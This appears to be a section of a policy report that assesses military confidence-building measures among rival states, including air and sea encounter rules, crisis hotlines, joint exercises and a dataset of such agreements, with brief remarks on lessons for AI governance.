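American and Chinese aircraft have flown under the same non-binding rules since 2015, but the number of dangerous encounters has risen and fallen. Koh (2023) traces this pattern in *Confidence and Security Building Measures in Southeast Asia's Maritime Domain*. In May 2016, two Chinese fighters flew within 15 metres of an American surveillance plane, which Washington called a violation of the new rules. Another "unsafe" encounter followed in February 2017. There were no major reported incidents from late 2018 to at least 2020. Dangerous intercepts then increased, and in December 2022 a Chinese fighter came within about six metres of an American reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea.

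In October 2023 the Pentagon released images of some aircraft intercepts. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon releases footage of hundreds of ‘highly concerning’ aircraft intercepts* reports more than 180 in two years, more than in the whole previous decade, so the annual rate rose at least fivefold. *China’s air and maritime coercion*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, adds that the Pentagon gave details of only 15 of them. The rules for ships were also under strain. In June 2023 a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, although both navies had accepted the code.

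The Pentagon decides which intercepts count as coercive and when to publish them, and it released these images shortly before its annual report on China. Even so, a change in counting is unlikely to explain all of a fivefold rise. The memorandum was in force throughout and did not prevent the rise.

The review process had also broken down. China cancelled the yearly maritime safety talks to punish Washington after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In 1980, by contrast, the Pentagon had decided that a crisis was a reason to hold the review. The Department of Defense's *2024 China Military Power Report* records that in 2023 the Chinese military largely refused, cancelled or ignored regular meetings and requests to talk. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Admiral John Aquilino, the American commander in the Pacific, said Chinese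 regional commanders had not accepted any of his requests to speak to them in two and a half years.

At a summit in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume military communication at all levels. A year later, the Pentagon reported that risky intercepts of American aircraft had fallen since late 2023 compared with the previous two years, but gave no figure. CBS News noted that the decline coincided with more talks between the two countries. "Late 2023" is too vague to show whether the decline began after the summit or before it, perhaps as a gesture to prepare for the meeting.

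The rules had not changed, so leaders' decisions better explain the change in numbers. Chinese aircraft continued unsafe manoeuvres near the forces of American allies, which suggests that Beijing changed its conduct towards Washington in particular, rather than training its pilots to fly more carefully in general. But friendly relations cannot explain everything, because the quiet spell from late 2018 came in the middle of a US-China trade war.

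The memorandum may still have helped once Beijing wanted fewer incidents. It described a safe intercept, so commanders did not need to negotiate one, and it gave both sides a reason to meet. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that the two militaries met in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026 and reviewed how they had carried out the rules. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) adds that they agreed on topics for a working group in 2027. Neither account gives the number of incidents or describes any dispute the meeting resolved. Such discretion also helped the US-Soviet reviews, but it makes the effect hard for outsiders to judge.

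A rival can behave more safely at sea without becoming less assertive. In *Shifting waters*, Townshend and Medcalf observed that during China's island-building, its navy and coastguard were taking fewer tactical risks and Beijing was backing confidence-building measures it had earlier refused. They argued that this lowered the risk of accidents while also helping China press its claims. China was already strengthening its position by dredging, so it had little reason to risk a collision.

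### India and China: no guns, but clubs

A 1996 agreement between India and China forbids either side to open fire within two kilometres of the Line of Actual Control, the disputed line between their forces. It also requires soldiers who come face to face to exercise self-restraint and avoid escalation. In the Galwan brawl of June 2020, soldiers obeyed the ban on gunfire but broke the more general promise of restraint. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths.

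There is some evidence that the ban shaped what happened. When critics at home asked why Indian soldiers had not defended themselves, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, replied that they had carried weapons but that the practice under the 1996 agreement and a later one was not to use them in such confrontations. This explanation was politically convenient, since it answered the charge that the government had sent unarmed men to their deaths. But armed soldiers would usually fire if twenty of their comrades were being killed, and a rule they had trained under for years is a plausible reason why these soldiers did not.

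The rule weakened afterwards but did not collapse. India reportedly gave its commanders more freedom to use firearms in exceptional circumstances. In September 2020 someone fired warning shots near Pangong Lake, the first gunfire on the line in 45 years, and each country blamed the other. Soldiers brawled again near Tawang in December 2022, but without guns.

Other parts of the agreement held up much worse. It discourages exercises of more than one division (about 15,000 troops) close to the line, but both countries moved tens of thousands of soldiers towards it in 2020. They had also never agreed where the line runs, so a patrol could believe it was on its own side while the other army saw an intrusion. Both could then claim to be following the rules, which is much harder to do after firing a gun.

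The Indian and Chinese armies finished separating at the last friction points after a deal in October 2024. The Pentagon's 2025 report, quoted in the EurAsian Times' *U.S.-China Tensions Escalate; Beijing Slams U.S. Report On Nuclear Silos*, suggests that China probably wants to use the calm to stop India drawing closer to the United States, and that India probably remains sceptical of Chinese motives. The firearms ban helped limit the violence of 2020, but settling the standoff took four years of military and diplomatic talks.

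### Korea's buffer zones

In September 2018, the defence ministers of North and South Korea agreed to stop artillery drills and large field exercises within five kilometres of the line that divides the peninsula, and to keep aircraft out of wider zones on either side. They set up similar buffer zones at sea. Each army also removed 11 guard posts from the demilitarised zone, and soldiers crossed the line to check the other side's work. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, ratified the agreement without a vote in parliament.

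The first year went well, but the agreement depended on a diplomatic opening that ended when talks between the United States and North Korea failed in 2019. North Korea fired artillery inside a buffer zone that November, and repeatedly in late 2022. In November 2023, after the North launched a spy satellite, South Korea suspended the no-fly clause so that it could resume surveillance near the border. Two days after the launch, the North declared that it would no longer be bound by the agreement, and it began to restore its guard posts. The South suspended the rest of the agreement in June 2024 after the North sent balloons carrying rubbish across the border.

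South Korea gave up the flight restrictions because it relies on aircraft to watch North Korean artillery within range of Seoul, and the no-fly zone made it harder to see an attack coming. A rule that prevents accidents can increase the danger of a surprise attack. Conservatives in the South had objected to the no-fly zone from the start. President Lee Jae-myung promised in August 2025 to restore the agreement step by step, but the North rebuffed his government's overtures. The South can hold back its own drills, but a buffer zone protects both sides only if both observe it. Five years of partial compliance therefore left no working arrangement for a later government to resume.

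### The Aegean

Greece and Turkey are both NATO members, but they disagree about airspace, seabed rights and the status of some islets in the Aegean Sea. In 1988 their foreign ministers agreed on measures that included a pause in military exercises during the summer tourist season. The measures did not prevent a confrontation in January 1996 over the islets of Imia (Kardak in Turkish), during which three Greek officers died in a helicopter crash. In May 2006 a Greek and a Turkish fighter collided near Karpathos, killing the Greek pilot. The two governments quickly contained the incident, but their aircraft kept intercepting each other.

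Greece publishes yearly counts of Turkish airspace violations, which ran into the thousands in the late 2010s and early 2020s. The counts are a poor measure of danger. Greece claims ten nautical miles of airspace around its coasts but only six of territorial sea, and Turkey recognises only six miles of airspace. Greece therefore counts a Turkish jet eight miles from a Greek island as a violation, while Turkey considers the flight lawful. The totals also combine brief crossings with mock combat between armed aircraft, which is far more likely to kill someone.

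Changes over time are more informative, since Greece applied the same definition throughout. Violations fell steeply after the earthquakes in Turkey in February 2023, when Greece sent rescuers and the two governments began to repair relations. In December they signed the Athens Declaration, which promises friendly relations and confidence-building measures and states that it is not legally binding. Violations had already fallen by then, so the declaration cannot have started the decline. At most, it helped both governments continue a policy they had already chosen, much as the US-China memorandum may have done after the 2023 summit.

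### Fear of accidents

The agreements differ most in how the parties dealt with breaches.

| Agreement | Clearest rule | Where the parties raised breaches | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet, 1972 | No mock attacks | Yearly navy review, held even in 1980 | Incidents fell and the rules survived crises |
| US-China, 2014–15 | No unsafe approaches | Yearly review, which China cancelled in 2022 | Risky intercepts rose sharply, then fell |
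| India-China, 1996 | No gunfire near the line | Meetings of local commanders and diplomats | The gun ban mostly held, but soldiers died |
| Korea, 2018 | No drills or flights in set zones | A planned joint military committee that never met | Both sides abandoned it in 2023–24 |
| Greece-Turkey, 1988 | No exercises in high summer | Occasional talks between ministries | Calm depended on political relations |

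The Korean agreement had the most precise rules and the only mutual inspections in the table, but it did not last. Breaches were easy to see, and with no working committee to discuss them, Seoul's list of violations became an argument for leaving. The US Navy had a similar list in April 1980 and took it to Moscow. Easily observed rules seem to last longer when the parties can complain about breaches without first deciding whether to end the agreement.

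A meeting helps only if both sides are willing to attend, which depends on how much harm each expects from an accident. The Soviet navy feared that an inexperienced captain might start a war. Indian and Chinese commanders had reason to fear that one shot between their nuclear-armed armies would lead to many more. Chinese leaders, according to Redden and Saunders, regarded the risk from encounters with American aircraft as limited and manageable, and some danger served their purpose. In such a case, following a safety rule means giving up a means of pressure, and a government will comply when it has another reason to want calm.

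Redden and Saunders expected in 2012 that China might come to value mutual restraint within 10 to 15 years, as its navy and economic interests spread around the world and its own ships became easier to harass. The intercepts of 2021 to 2023 showed no sign of this. Intercepts have fallen since, which could mean that China is starting to value restraint, or could be a concession that Beijing can withdraw after the next quarrel over Taiwan.

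## Were hotlines used when they were needed?

Unlike rules of conduct, which apply every time two forces meet, a hotline works only if one government decides to call and the other decides to answer. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, lists more than a dozen pairs of governments that have agreed on a hotline since Moscow and Washington did in 1963. Some of these lines barely exist. India and China, for example, reportedly agreed on one in 2010 but had apparently still not settled the details a decade later. The table covers six crises in which a line was in place.

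| Crisis | Who could call | Was the call made? | Was it answered? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington, June 1967 | Heads of government | Yes, once war had begun | Yes | Reassurance, a Soviet threat, then a ceasefire |
| India-Pakistan, March 2022 | Senior army commanders | Reportedly not | No call | Pakistan prepared a strike but held back |
| US-China, February 2023 | Defence ministers | Yes, by Washington | No | China publicly defended its refusal |
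| North and South Korea, from April 2023 | Liaison and military duty officers | Yes, by Seoul | No | No regular contact by January 2026 |
| India-Pakistan, May 2025 | Directors of military operations | Yes, by Pakistan | Yes | A ceasefire the same afternoon |
| China-Japan, December 2025 | Defence ministries | No sign of it | No sign of it | A public quarrel over advance notice |

### The teletype of 1963

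During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. Under the agreement reprinted in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each government had to keep a direct link working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. Neither had to send or answer messages. The link was a teletype, which prints typed text. Simon and Simon (2017) explain in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that planners feared angry outbursts and mistranslation on a telephone, and thought writing would give leaders time to think.

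The hotline's first real test came in 1967, when the Soviet Union was arming Egypt and Syria and the United States was backing Israel. Neither the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, nor President Johnson used it between 12 May and 4 June, while Egypt expelled UN troops from the Sinai and closed Israel's route to the Red Sea. After Israel attacked on 5 June, Kosygin wrote to Johnson, and the two exchanged 19 messages in six days. Kosygin started all but one of the exchanges.

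President Johnson opened a hotline exchange with Moscow on 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces torpedoed the USS Liberty and the US fleet sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet leaders could have mistaken the flight for an American attack on Egypt, so Johnson wrote that the planes were only going to investigate. The Soviet premier, Kosygin, replied about an hour later that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, called this a very successful use of the line that had made a big impression on the Russians.

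Official documents in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* make the message look less decisive. An American official telephoned the Soviet embassy with the same news at 10:15, an hour before the hotline message left Washington at 11:17. The fleet had recalled the planes by 11:25, a minute after Moscow received the message. Johnson's description was also incomplete, because the fleet's commander had earlier authorised the pilots to use force to protect the ship. Kosygin could not check the description and took Johnson's word.

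An exchange two days earlier had a clearer effect. Soviet media were reporting that American planes had joined the Israeli attack, and complaints from American diplomats had achieved little. When Johnson complained over the hotline, Moscow asked the crews of its ships in the Mediterranean whether the reports were true. They said no, and Soviet media dropped the charge. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats went on rebutting an accusation that Moscow no longer made.

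On 10 June, with Israel still advancing in Syria, Kosygin used the same link to threaten that the Soviet Union would take action, "including military", if the fighting did not stop within hours. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm those words. Johnson sent a calm reply, but also approved turning the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, the CIA director expected Soviet submarines to report the turn to Moscow at once. The fighting died down that morning, partly because Israel had taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

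Later leaders also used the link to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger recalled sending a message during the 1971 India-Pakistan war "to keep up the pressure", and President Carter claimed to have used it to send the toughest message of his presidency after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

### A missile fired by mistake

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile, which was unarmed (Kimball 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*), damaged some homes but hurt nobody. People familiar with the matter told BNN Bloomberg (2022) that Pakistan had prepared to launch a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was amiss. They also said India did not use the direct line between the two armies' top commanders to explain the accident.

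India did not publicly admit the launch until 11 March 2022, two days after it happened, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Sources disagree on whether India warned Pakistan privately before then. CASS, a Pakistani research institute, wrote that Pakistani officials had received no word by hotline or any other route. Unnamed Indian sources said that India had told Pakistan, but would not say when or at what level. CASS also wrote that no official Indian statement mentioned a warning, which counts against the Indian sources' account, although CASS is hardly neutral.

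The two countries' 2005 agreement on missile notices did not require a call, because it covers tests of ballistic missiles and this was a cruise missile fired by accident. The hotline also belonged to the armies, while the air force had made the mistake. Embarrassment may also have discouraged a call. Kadidal (2022), in *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*, reports that an Indian inquiry found that officers had departed from standard procedure, and that India dismissed three of them.

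Both governments projected calm afterwards, according to *Not much happened after India's accidental cruise missile launch into Pakistan*, from CISAC, a Stanford research centre. If the unnamed sources are right, that calm depended on Pakistani officers guessing correctly without help from India. Of all the cases here, this is the closest to an AI accident.

### The ceasefire call of 10 May 2025

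Three years later the two armies did use their line. An armed group killed 26 civilians in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April 2025, and in May India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days. At 15:35 Indian time on 10 May, Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart. According to a statement by India's foreign secretary, reported in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, they agreed to stop all firing on land, in the air and at sea from 17:00 that day.

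The truce nearly failed that night. Michigan Public's *India and Pakistan accuse each other of violating ceasefire* (2025) describes explosions in two large cities in Indian-controlled Kashmir within hours, with each government blaming the other. The next day, India complained of violations in a hotline message and threatened to answer any repetition "fiercely and punitively", according to PTI's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025). The officers talked for about 45 minutes on 12 May and agreed to keep up weekly contact, according to Aaj News' *Pakistan, India DGMOs establish first hotline contact* (2025), which said the ceasefire had largely held.

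Governments disagree about how much the line achieved. President Trump announced that American mediation had secured the ceasefire (Arms Control Association, *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that he and Vice President Vance had been in touch with both prime ministers over the previous two days (OPB, 2025). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, later told Trump that the two militaries had settled the ceasefire directly (DW).

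Both accounts may be partly true. American pressure could have helped persuade the governments to stop, but someone still had to set a time and make sure both armies received the same order. The hotline worked well for this, but it had not prevented the preceding four days of strikes.

The two officers were also using an established channel. In February 2021 their offices had issued a joint statement recommitting both armies to a 2003 ceasefire, and firing across the border fell significantly, according to Nukta. But a separate line between the two foreign ministries, agreed in 2004, has been described as moribund, according to Miller.

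### Calls that Beijing did not take

On 4 February 2023 American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic. Washington said it was spying, and Beijing called it a civilian weather balloon. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined (CNN, 2023). Five days later a spokesman for China's defence ministry confirmed the refusal and said the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue" (The Washington Times, 2023).

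The refusal probably did little immediate harm, because the balloon was already down. The ministry's reason is more worrying, because if China takes calls only when the atmosphere is good, it will not answer during most crises. Dangerous intercepts of American aircraft were rising in the same period, so a collision could easily have happened while China was not answering.

China and Japan began operating a system for reporting air and sea incidents in 2018, and added a hotline between their defence ministries in March 2023. Defence Blog's *Japan frustrated as China ignores crisis hotline calls* cites Japanese officials who told a trade site that the two sides had used the hotline only once, for a courtesy call of about 20 minutes between ministers. Neither side used it when a Japanese destroyer accidentally entered Chinese waters in July 2024.

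On 6 December 2025, Chinese military aircraft directed radar at Japanese fighters over the high seas southeast of Okinawa. Fighters use radar both to search and to aim weapons, so a pilot who detects it may fear an attack. Three days later, Jiji Press' *Japan-China Hotline Seen Not Functioning after Radar Incident* (2025) cited sources who said the hotline did not appear to be working.

The two governments argued in public instead. The Japanese defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said China had issued neither a notice to airmen nor a navigation warning, according to Asia News Network's *Japan's Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi says China did not issue advance notice* (2025). China's defence ministry said it had told Japan about the drill beforehand, according to Asia News Network's *Japan's Defence Minister Koizumi to speak with British, Philippine counterparts* (2025). Both statements could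 be true if China had notified Japan some other way, and a call between the ministries might have settled the matter. Koizumi discussed the incident by telephone for about 40 minutes on 12 December, but the call was with the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Friday, December 12, 2025* (2025).

### Silence from Pyongyang

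The two Koreas opened their first line in 1971 and later had dozens. Duty officers called at fixed times to keep the lines in use. Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Unreachable for Four Days... Government Weighs Unilateral Communication Blockade* gives the schedule as 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays through the liaison office, and 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. daily between the militaries.

Routine use did not keep the inter-Korean hotlines open. Dominguez's *Pyongyang failing to answer military hotline amid tensions over US-South Korean exercise* reports that North Korea stopped answering in August 2021 while it was criticising South Korea's exercises with the United States. It answered again after nearly two months, according to NK News' *North Korea answers inter-Korean hotline for first time in nearly 2 months*. Ji's *Inter-Korean military hotlines go unanswered for three days* (2023) found that the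 North stopped again on 7 April 2023, this time without explanation. Nearly three years later it was still reluctant to resume contact, although South Korea's President Lee wanted to, according to *Lee Jae-myung's Inter-Korean Policy* (2026) from the Polish research institute PISM.

The silence on the hotline mattered when South Koreans allegedly flew drones into the North four times between September 2025 and January 2026. The suspects included an intelligence employee and two serving officers, and governments are meant to use hotlines to explain this kind of unauthorised act by their own people. South Korea's President Lee expressed regret in public on 6 April 2026, and Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, responded favourably the same day, according to ISW (2026), a Washington think tank. Her response suggests that Pyongyang could reply quickly when it wanted to.

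### Why governments stay silent

A government can punish a rival by refusing its calls, without moving ships or giving up trade, and can later offer to resume talking as if that were a concession. China cancelled military talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and refused a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. North Korea stopped answering in protest at US-South Korean military exercises. Refusing calls becomes more useful the more the other government shows that it wants the line.

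Suppose, for illustration, that ignoring a hotline is worth 1 unit a week to a government as pressure on its rival, and that an incident the hotline could have contained would do 500 units of harm. If the chance of such an incident is 1 in 1,000 each week, the expected harm from silence is 0.5 units a week, and the government stays quiet. If tension raises the chance to 1 in 200, the expected harm rises to 2.5 units, and the government should start answering. This may help explain why Pakistan called in the middle of a war, while North Korea has ignored the phone in quieter years. The danger is that an accident can happen in a quiet week, when the line is still off.

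Officials may also have no authority to say anything useful. In June 1967 the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, decided its position on a ceasefire in a session that ended at about 3 a.m., but Kosygin's message did not go out for another ten hours. Meanwhile the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations asked for new instructions after the Politburo had gone to bed. He later agreed to a ceasefire without the Israeli withdrawal that Kosygin had demanded over the hotline. The link between leaders was faster than the channels to their own diplomats. Chinese officers probably face a similar difficulty, since the armed forces answer to the Communist Party's leadership. An officer who explains an accident before Beijing has settled on its account could contradict it.

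A third reason is the fear that talking rewards provocation. While drafting the reply to Kosygin's threat, Johnson's advisers worried that too polite an answer would look like backing down. When North Korea challenged the South's sea boundaries in December 1973, American officials debated at length whether the two Koreas should open their hotline before recommending it. Calling first can be just as awkward. *Pakistan proposed military pause, reveals India*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS, presented the ceasefire call of May 2025 as Pakistan's request and as a rebuke to Pakistan. Generals who expect such headlines have a reason to wait for the other side to call.

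Chinese officials and analysts also object to crisis lines on principle. In their view, the danger in the western Pacific comes from American ships and aircraft patrolling close to China. If a reliable line made those patrols safer, Washington could run more of them, and China would be helping to protect operations it wants to stop. The same reasoning would explain the dangerous intercepts Redden and Saunders described.

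The argument is coherent, but it works only if the United States changes its patrols sharply in response to risk. If a hotline halved the chance that any one patrol led to a crisis, the United States would have to more than double its patrols before the total danger rose. Its actual response seems weaker, since it kept flying through 2022 and 2023 despite the rise in dangerous intercepts. The argument also does not fit the balloon affair, in which the aircraft over foreign territory was Chinese, and punishment explains that refusal better.

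### What the working lines had in common

The calls of 8 June 1967 and 10 May 2025 succeeded when both governments already feared escalation more than they valued silence. The people on each call could also commit their side or had been told what to agree to. The hotlines deserve limited credit, because governments that want to talk usually find a way. Washington could reach Moscow through the Soviet embassy in 1967, India and Pakistan had American intermediaries in 2025, and the Koreas used public statements in 2026. A hotline mainly saves time and lets each side know that the message is genuine.

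Regular use of a hotline seems to help when both sides need the information exchanged. Miller finds that American and Russian forces in Syria apparently used theirs often, since both were flying combat missions in the same airspace and could lose aircraft without it. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow set up in 1987 are similar. They are staffed around the clock and handle the notices that arms control agreements require, so officials have reason to communicate even when relations are bad. The Korean duty calls mostly confirmed that somebody was there, and Pyongyang lost little by dropping them.

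None of this would necessarily have helped in March 2022. India and Pakistan had a line that both armies used, but no war had yet frightened them into calling. They seem to have lacked an instruction to report an accident at once. An officer with such an instruction does not have to decide, with a missile already in the air, whether a call would look like weakness. Washington and Moscow had partly addressed this problem in 1971, when their agreement on nuclear accidents specified some of the circumstances in which they would use the hotline.

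## What do joint exercises and statistics across many rivalries show?

Hotlines and notices let rivals exchange messages, while in a joint exercise their crews carry out a shared plan in the same place. But most joint exercises are held among friendly states, and many prepare for war with a particular rival. Because training with a rival may reassure it and training with allies against it may alarm it, evidence about one is a poor guide to the other.

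### Drills with a rival

Joint exercises came late to the ASEAN Regional Forum. Its 1995 Concept Paper deferred a mechanism for mobilising disaster relief to the medium or long term. The Philippines and the United States hosted the first field exercise, a disaster-relief drill, in 2009. Indonesia and Japan hosted the next in 2011, Thailand and South Korea in 2013, and Malaysia and China in 2015.

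Disaster relief is an easy subject for rivals because it doesn't affect their territorial claims and reveals little about how their armies fight. But the drills didn't address those disputed claims. China was still building islands in the Spratlys when it co-hosted the 2015 exercise, and nothing in the rescue plans required it to stop.

The drills may not have done much for disaster relief either. Six months after the 2013 round, Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines. Governments sent most of their help directly to Manila, and the Forum had no force of its own to send. China, then in a dispute with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, first offered $100,000. After widespread criticism, it gave more and sent a hospital ship.

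In October 2018 the navies of China and ASEAN held a drill closer to the real problem, rehearsing search and rescue off Zhanjiang, in southern China, and using the signals of the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The working group on the 2002 Declaration had shelved safety of navigation as too contentious, so holding the drill was progress. But it trained navies, and China presses its claims mostly with coastguard ships and fishing militia. Vietnam took part, yet from July to October 2019 Chinese coastguard vessels escorted a survey ship through Vietnam's exclusive economic zone near Vanguard Bank, in a standoff with Vietnamese ships.

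Southeast Asian governments had their own reasons to take part. In a Stanford dissertation, *The causes and consequences of joint military exercises*, Bernhardt (2020) compiled data on more than 5,000 joint exercises and found that they have become more common since 1980, including between states with no defence alliance. Bernhardt attributes the growth outside alliances partly to armed forces wanting new missions after the Cold War, and partly to peacekeeping and disaster work, which often require new partners. Exercises also let countries caught between major powers stay on good terms with both. ASEAN's navies held a similar drill with the United States in September 2019, 11 months after the one with China. Taking part is therefore weak evidence that a country's dispute with China has eased.

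The Rim of the Pacific exercise (RIMPAC), which the US Navy leads around Hawaii every two years, is a better test of whether an invitation can influence a rival. China first took part in 2014, with four ships, and also sent an uninvited surveillance ship. Eighteen days after the exercise ended, a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American patrol aircraft east of Hainan. China returned with five ships in 2016 and stayed even after an international tribunal ruled against its South China Sea claims partway through the exercise.

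In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to the exercise, calling this an initial response to the militarisation of the South China Sea. Congress later barred China from future rounds unless it stopped reclaiming land there and removed its weapons. China kept the weapons and did not take part. The islands mattered far more to Beijing than a place in the exercise, so neither the invitation nor its withdrawal was likely to change Chinese policy. But the withdrawal ended a regular occasion for the two navies to work together.

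A 1999 American statute also limits what the two militaries can practise. It forbids contacts that would expose advanced fighting methods to the Chinese military, except in search and rescue and humanitarian work. This is the trade-off between reassurance and exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it leaves rivals practising mainly the tasks they are least likely to fight over. Joint testing of AI models would face the same trade-off.

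### Drills against a rival

The Helsinki rules on advance notice were mainly a response to exercises in which allies rehearse for war near a rival's border. In *Deterrence and Restraint*, Kuo and Blankenship (2022) count a new multinational exercise every 8.9 days on average and examine whether such exercises make conflicts escalate.

They expect the answer to depend on whether the participants are allies. A state that trains with strong partners outside an alliance may overestimate their support. In 2008 Georgia joined Sea Breeze, an exercise with 16 countries, five of them NATO members. A month later, President Saakashvili, who felt he had Western backing, sent forces against the capital of breakaway South Ossetia, and Russia intervened. An alliance sets limits on what its members will do for each other, so a strong member can restrain a reckless one. NATO's annual Reforger exercises, for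 example, never led to fighting with the Warsaw Pact.

Kuo and Blankenship tested this theory on data from 1973 to 2003, in which each pair of states appears twice, once with each state as the possible initiator. Their model first estimates what leads states to start conflicts, then whether exercises make conflicts escalate. Without the first stage, exercises could seem to cause clashes that came from older hostility. They found that exercises in general did not escalate conflict, and that exercises among allies made escalation less likely, both by the participants and by the states the exercises were directed against.

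The model adjusts for which states start conflicts, but not for which states hold exercises. If allies train mostly where they are already strong enough to deter an attack, their exercises will coincide with calm without causing it.

In *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula*, Bernhardt and Sukin (2021) studied how North Korea responds to South Korea's joint exercises, from verbal threats to costly signals such as missile tests. They concluded that the exercises did not deter North Korea. It responded with more provocative language and actions, and reacted more strongly to exercises that posed a greater threat. This pattern is hard to explain if North Korea merely used the exercises as an excuse, because a small exercise would serve almost as well as a large one.

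An earlier study, D'Orazio's *War Games* (2012), found the opposite. It compared new data on US-South Korean exercises with a computer-coded record of events and found that North Korea did not systematically escalate its words or behaviour during or near them. The results may differ partly because D'Orazio wrote before Kim Jong Un's missile tests multiplied. An average over all exercises could also hide a strong reaction to the most threatening ones.

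Individual cases can look more convincing than they are. In March 2015 North Korea launched two short-range missiles a few hours before the annual Key Resolve and Foal Eagle exercises began, and CSIS's *Exactly How Provocative are U.S.-ROK Military Exercises?* called the timing hardly a coincidence. That is probably right, but a government that intends to test missiles anyway may move a launch to the week of an exercise. The exercise would then change the date of the launch but not the number of launches.

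The Korean results are compatible with Kuo and Blankenship's. The United States and South Korea are allies, and their exercises have drawn threats and missile launches but no war. The launches still add some risk, because somebody could mistake any of these tests for an attack.

If exercises provoke a rival, suspending them could be a confidence-building measure. Korea Economic Institute's *One Piece of a Larger Puzzle* notes that Washington and Seoul suspended their Team Spirit exercise in 1992 and from 1994 to 1996, while they dealt with the first North Korean nuclear crisis and negotiated the Agreed Framework. They held the exercise in 1993, and that March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But North Korea was also resisting nuclear inspectors' demands at the time, which explains the announcement at least as well.

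The timing also makes it hard to credit the 2018 suspension of exercises for North Korea's pause in long-range missile tests. President Trump halted large exercises after meeting Kim Jong Un that June, but North Korea had already stopped the tests in November 2017. The suspension may have prolonged the pause, but North Korea resumed short-range launches in May 2019.

### A scale for 303 measures

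To test whether rivals with more confidence-building measures generally fight less, researchers need records of many rivalries. *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues at the University of Tübingen, records 303 measures among 125 pairs of rivals between 1945 and 2006. These are 187 bilateral treaties, 61 multilateral treaties and 55 international organisations. The dataset has 5,959 entries, each covering one pair in one year.

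The list of rivals is based on historical evidence that governments saw each other as threatening competitors. A list based on the number of clashes would have left out rivals that managed their hostility without fighting, and confidence-building measures may have worked best in those cases.

The team graded every measure on a five-point scale of expected effectiveness.

| Level | What the states agree to | Example |
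|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single exchange of information | India-China agreement on peace along the Line of Actual Control |
| 2 | A single limit on behaviour | India-Pakistan ban on chemical weapons, 1992 |
| 3 | Regular exchange of information | US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 |
| 4 | Lasting limits with verification | Argentina-Brazil agreement on peaceful nuclear energy, 1991 |
| 5 | Shared defence or foreign policy | NATO |

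Bernauer and colleagues base their grades on the theory of costly signals, giving higher grades to measures that are harder for a government to accept. The grades do not depend on what happened after the signing, so anyone using the scale to show that costly measures work better would still need separate evidence of peace or conflict.

Some coding choices would also make measures look better than they are. The list of rivals includes former enemies from the Second World War, such as the United States and Germany. An air-defence programme that the United States and West Germany agreed on in 1989, after decades as allies, therefore counts as a level 5 confidence-building measure. In most cases, the team did not record when states left or abandoned an agreement, because it assumed that rivals who often break agreements would sign few of them. A measure that a government has stopped following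 can therefore remain in the data as if it were still working.

The scale is also a poor fit for forums. An organisation counts as a regular exchange of information only if its ministers meet at least once a year. The ASEAN Regional Forum's ministers meet yearly, so it would seem to qualify for the same level as the Incidents at Sea Agreement, although the two have very different records. The dataset also includes totals that add up the levels, so five declarations of peaceful intent can score as much as one shared alliance.

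For AI, a bigger limitation is that the study covers only agreements formalised in a treaty or founding document, which leaves out most non-binding texts.

The dataset's manual announced an article by Hasenclever, Bernauer and Kamis, then under review at *International Organization*, that used part of the data. The article's title called confidence-building measures the "missing link" in the democratic peace, the observation that democracies almost never fight each other. The article is not in Hasenclever's December 2019 publication list (Hasenclever 2019, *Schriftenverzeichnis*), so the test apparently went unpublished. The dataset is still a useful record of what rivals signed, but it has not settled whether signing made them more peaceful.

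### Who signs

Any such test would also have to account for selection bias, because rivals choose whether to sign. Ling compiled another dataset and found that rivals differ widely in the number and kinds of measures they adopt, and that several factors were associated with a higher probability of agreement. If some of those factors also make conflict less likely, even useless measures will seem to work, as in the invented example where calm pairs were more likely to have hotlines.

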